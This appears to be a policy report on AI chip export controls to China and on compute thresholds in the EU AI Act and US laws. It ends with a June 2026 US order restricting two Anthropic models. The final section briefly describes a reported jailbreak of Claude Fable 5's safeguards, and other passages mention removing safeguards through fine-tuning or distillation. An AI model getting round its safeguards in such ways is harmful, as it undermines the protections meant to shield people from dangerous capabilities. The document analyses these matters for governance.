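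The shortage of Nvidia chips in China is partly the result of Chinese policy, not just US controls. According to Brookings, a research institution in Washington, the US government agreed in July 2025 to license sales of the weaker H20, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy it. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200. Moonshot reportedly had to get round both Chinese import controls and American export controls to obtain chips for K3.

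Some chips also get past the export controls, though how many is disputed. Barik describes trade data in which China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $600 million worth, even though both countries reported similar quantities. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smugglers declaring AI servers as ordinary computers, and estimates that the shipments could have contained 150,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about five times the combined peak speed of the 12,000 Blackwell GPUs in DePue's higher estimate. Fernholz attributes to Epoch a far larger estimate of about two million advanced chips entering China by disguised routes in 2024 and 2025. The two figures cover different routes and periods, and the larger may include weaker chips.

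The suspected trade fell sharply after Malaysia began requiring export permits in July 2025. Better enforcement may explain the drop, or the smugglers may have found another route. Chinese companies can get around the rules more simply by renting chips abroad. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that it made no sense to deny Chinese companies chips at home and let them use the same chips in Malaysia.

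Restrictions may even have helped Chinese developers in some ways. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the 2022 controls pushed them towards efficient designs, chips from other makers and open collaboration. If so, the controls may have encouraged the release of capable open-weight models, which anyone can download. The argument is plausible for DeepSeek's efficient designs but hard to test, because Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to save money and publish their models. The apparent return to the newest Nvidia chips in 2026 suggests that more compute was still needed despite the gains in efficiency.

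The weak part of the case for chip controls is the inference that less compute means less danger. Only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack, though less reliably than Mythos Preview. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, and they do little to stop people using a model once its developer has published it. The evidence supports a delay at most, and some of that delay would probably exist without the controls. A few months could still be valuable if software companies used the time to fix the flaws that the leading closed models had found.

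## Can a limit on training compute pick out dangerous models?

A limit on training compute can pick out models that deserve close testing, but it can't show which of them are dangerous. Several laws use such a limit, called a compute threshold. If training a model takes more than a set number of operations, its developer has to report it, test it or take precautions.

### Thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Status in late 2026 |
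|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
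| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The US order mainly required developers to share information. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes how companies had to tell the government about training runs above the threshold, including planned ones. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate rule covered clusters above a certain speed, much like the export limits of the 1990s. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In May 2025 his administration announced that it would rescind an export rule that used 10²⁶ operations to define "controlled models".

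California requires every developer above its compute threshold to publish a report when it releases a model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The revenue test reduces paperwork for small companies, but it doesn't measure danger. A new company with wealthy investors could train a very large model before it had much revenue.

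### How a developer can contest the EU presumption

The EU AI Act's category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The maximum fine for violations is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

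The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can challenge the presumption. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Since developers plan large runs in advance, they may have to notify it before training ends. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception because it is weaker than the most advanced models, but it has to provide evidence, such as test scores or forecasts from scaling laws. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

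A developer can't win this argument by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk and keeps the model in the category. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the developer's arguments.

The European Commission can also add a model to the category when it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has this power because such models may also pose systemic risks. Conversely, some models trained with a lot of compute fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. The guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the amount that normally indicates a general-purpose model. But the weather model can do only a narrow set of tasks.

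The EU therefore presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training compute exceeds a threshold, but evidence can overturn that presumption. The standard for "most advanced" rises as AI improves, while the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. In 2024, the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the frontier, but GPT-4.5, released the following year, probably took at least ten times as much compute to train.

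### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that training compute is the most practical measure for deciding which models to examine. A developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas a capability test needs an existing model. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

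Training compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less capable, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model, which is probably less risky.

Compute also costs money, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. These estimates assume cheap chip rental. Prices have been falling, so more companies can reach a fixed threshold each year.

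Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. It is related to loss, loss is related to capability, and capability is related to risk, but each of these links is loose. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The 0.8 is invented, but the example shows how three fairly strong relationships can combine into a weak one.

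For this reason, Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds mainly to trigger inexpensive duties, such as notification and testing, and basing most restrictions on the test results. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, whether or not they have been shown to be harmful.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in Transformer written when GPT-4 was current, argues that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the most capable language models. Regulators who watched the largest models would then have some warning before smaller ones gained the same abilities.

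GPT-5 weakens this argument because it beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, very likely with less training compute. Heim and Koessler had expected that post-training would not let a model match one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5's results don't refute this, because the gap in compute may have been smaller than that.

### Hooker's objections

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. She also points out that none of the policies included a reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

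Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best average score on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons exaggerate the change because they count parameters instead of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used about 3.5 trillion:

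Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The smaller model used about a fifth as much compute as the larger one. But both are below every general threshold in the table, so the example doesn't show a dangerous model escaping scrutiny.

Better evidence has appeared since. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in July 2026. If Moonshot trained it on 4,500 Blackwell GPUs, the higher published estimate, for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the total would be:

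4,500 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold but less than a third of California's. The number of chips is an estimate, and the length of the run is assumed from estimates for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Still, a threshold of 10²⁶ may well miss a model with serious hacking ability.

Hooker also objects that two models can use equal compute and pose very different risks. A developer might train one to refuse harmful requests and leave the other without safeguards, but both would have nearly the same FLOP count. This is a strong objection to using compute as a measure of danger, but a much weaker one to using it to decide which models to test, because the test would reveal the difference.

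Separate thresholds for different kinds of model have problems too. The US order's limit for biological models applied only to those trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Hooker adds that one protein model exceeded the limit by a factor of about six without seeming much riskier than its predecessors.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker overlooked what thresholds are for and misrepresented some of the existing rules. The reply is fair about the EU, since a developer can contest its classification and the Commission can add models below the threshold. But it doesn't answer her point about small models unless regulators examine models below the threshold.

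### Changing the threshold

Both sides agree that a fixed threshold will go out of date, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better methods are a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given loss falls 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Tests may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper chips let more small companies cross it, which gives regulators more companies to supervise.

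Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set top percentage of the models released each year. She would also base it on an index of several measures rather than compute alone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models a fixed threshold would cover and compares this with the number covered by a relative threshold, which includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

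| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned part of it to training released models and divided that part among large and small models as it was divided in 2017–2023. The data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones, so the totals may be too low. But developers may now use more of their compute for experiments and for running models, which could make the totals too high. Some of the models will never be available in the EU or the United States, so the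 forecast isn't a count of regulated models.

A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload fairly stable, but it would stop covering models that are no less dangerous than before. If the largest run grows four- or fivefold each year, a record-breaking model falls below the threshold after about a year and a half, when more people may have access to it. A relative threshold is useful for spotting new abilities, but regulators need another way to track old ones.

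*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capabilities indicate risk better than compute does and are easier to evaluate than risk itself. A regulator could therefore use compute to choose which models to test, then base safety requirements on the results. This depends on good tests, since AISI's hacking results suggest that a tester who gives a dangerous model only a small token budget might judge it safe.

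### Counting under the EU rules

To compare a model with a compute threshold, a developer has to know which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. Fine-tuning added little to the total at the time, and measuring the total again for every new version would have been a burden. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, so this advice looks out of date.

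Under the EU guidelines, developers generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens:

pretraining: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Some of those tokens came from a larger model with 400 billion parameters. It wrote 2 trillion tokens, of which the company kept the best tenth. Writing takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Unless the data are public, the company has to count the text it discarded as well:

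synthetic data: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In reinforcement learning, the new model then writes 4 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and learns from all of them. This takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 for writing and 6 for learning:

reinforcement learning: 8 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. It would have been below the threshold if it had covered only pretraining, or if it had left out the synthetic text that the company discarded.

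The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model that generated the synthetic data. If that model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the total for the new model. The exclusion is practical because a company may not know how much compute went into another company's model. But distillation can then transfer abilities from a model far above the threshold to one below it. The guidelines also exclude compute used for failed experiments, safety tests and training reward models.

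Developers must estimate total training compute to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. Models near the limit may therefore be misclassified by accident.

Hooker complained in 2024 that the rules didn't explain how to count training compute for mixture-of-experts models, and she suggested including every expert. DeepSeek V3 is above the EU's threshold if every expert is counted (about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) but below it if only those in use are counted (3.3 × 10²⁴). The later guidelines point to the lower figure, because they count the operations the chips actually perform.

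### When another company modifies a model

Many companies train open-weight models further. Under the EU guidelines, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model in the example. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

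artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that companies that exceed the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk take on all the duties for that category. Few will exceed it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly 25,000 times what the Tülu team used for its preference training. The rule spares thousands of small companies unnecessary work, but someone could remove a model's safeguards or strengthen a dangerous skill with far less compute than the limit.

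### Run-time compute

These totals exclude the compute that customers use to run the finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could defeat the whole approach, since a model below the threshold might perform as well as one above it if it had enough time to work on a problem. Adding run-time compute to the total would be difficult. The same model might use a few hundred tokens for one user's task and 100 million for another's, so the law would have to regulate each use as well as the model.

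Extra run-time compute helps only up to a point, though. According to the paper, a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more of it without substantial further research. AISI's results for older models are consistent with this. Training compute is therefore still a rough guide to what a model could do with a large run-time budget, but the relationship is too loose to support an exact threshold.

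*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several of these gaps and still treats thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to select models for extra attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, because run-time compute, distillation and fine-tuning can all raise a model's risk without adding much to its FLOP count. The gaps are most serious when a threshold is the only safeguard, and less serious when a regulator can also designate models below the threshold. The regulator first has to find out about those models, though.

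### The June 2026 order against two models

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models by name, without using a compute threshold. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

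Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A later article, *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), reports that the terms required US approval before foreign nationals could use the two models. Export controls usually cover the transfer of goods or technology, but this order also covered the mere use of a model.

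The government cited national security but did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as mostly asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

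That account comes from a company trying to get its products back online, and the government may have had information it didn't share. If Anthropic was right, though, the order removed two models but left similar capabilities available elsewhere.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad about an AI model.

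The reported reason for the order was that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. This had nothing to do with chips, and the model's training compute was the same before and after, so no compute threshold could have detected the change. A government needs some other power to respond to a problem like this. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, whereas developers can at least read a compute threshold in advance and plan for it.
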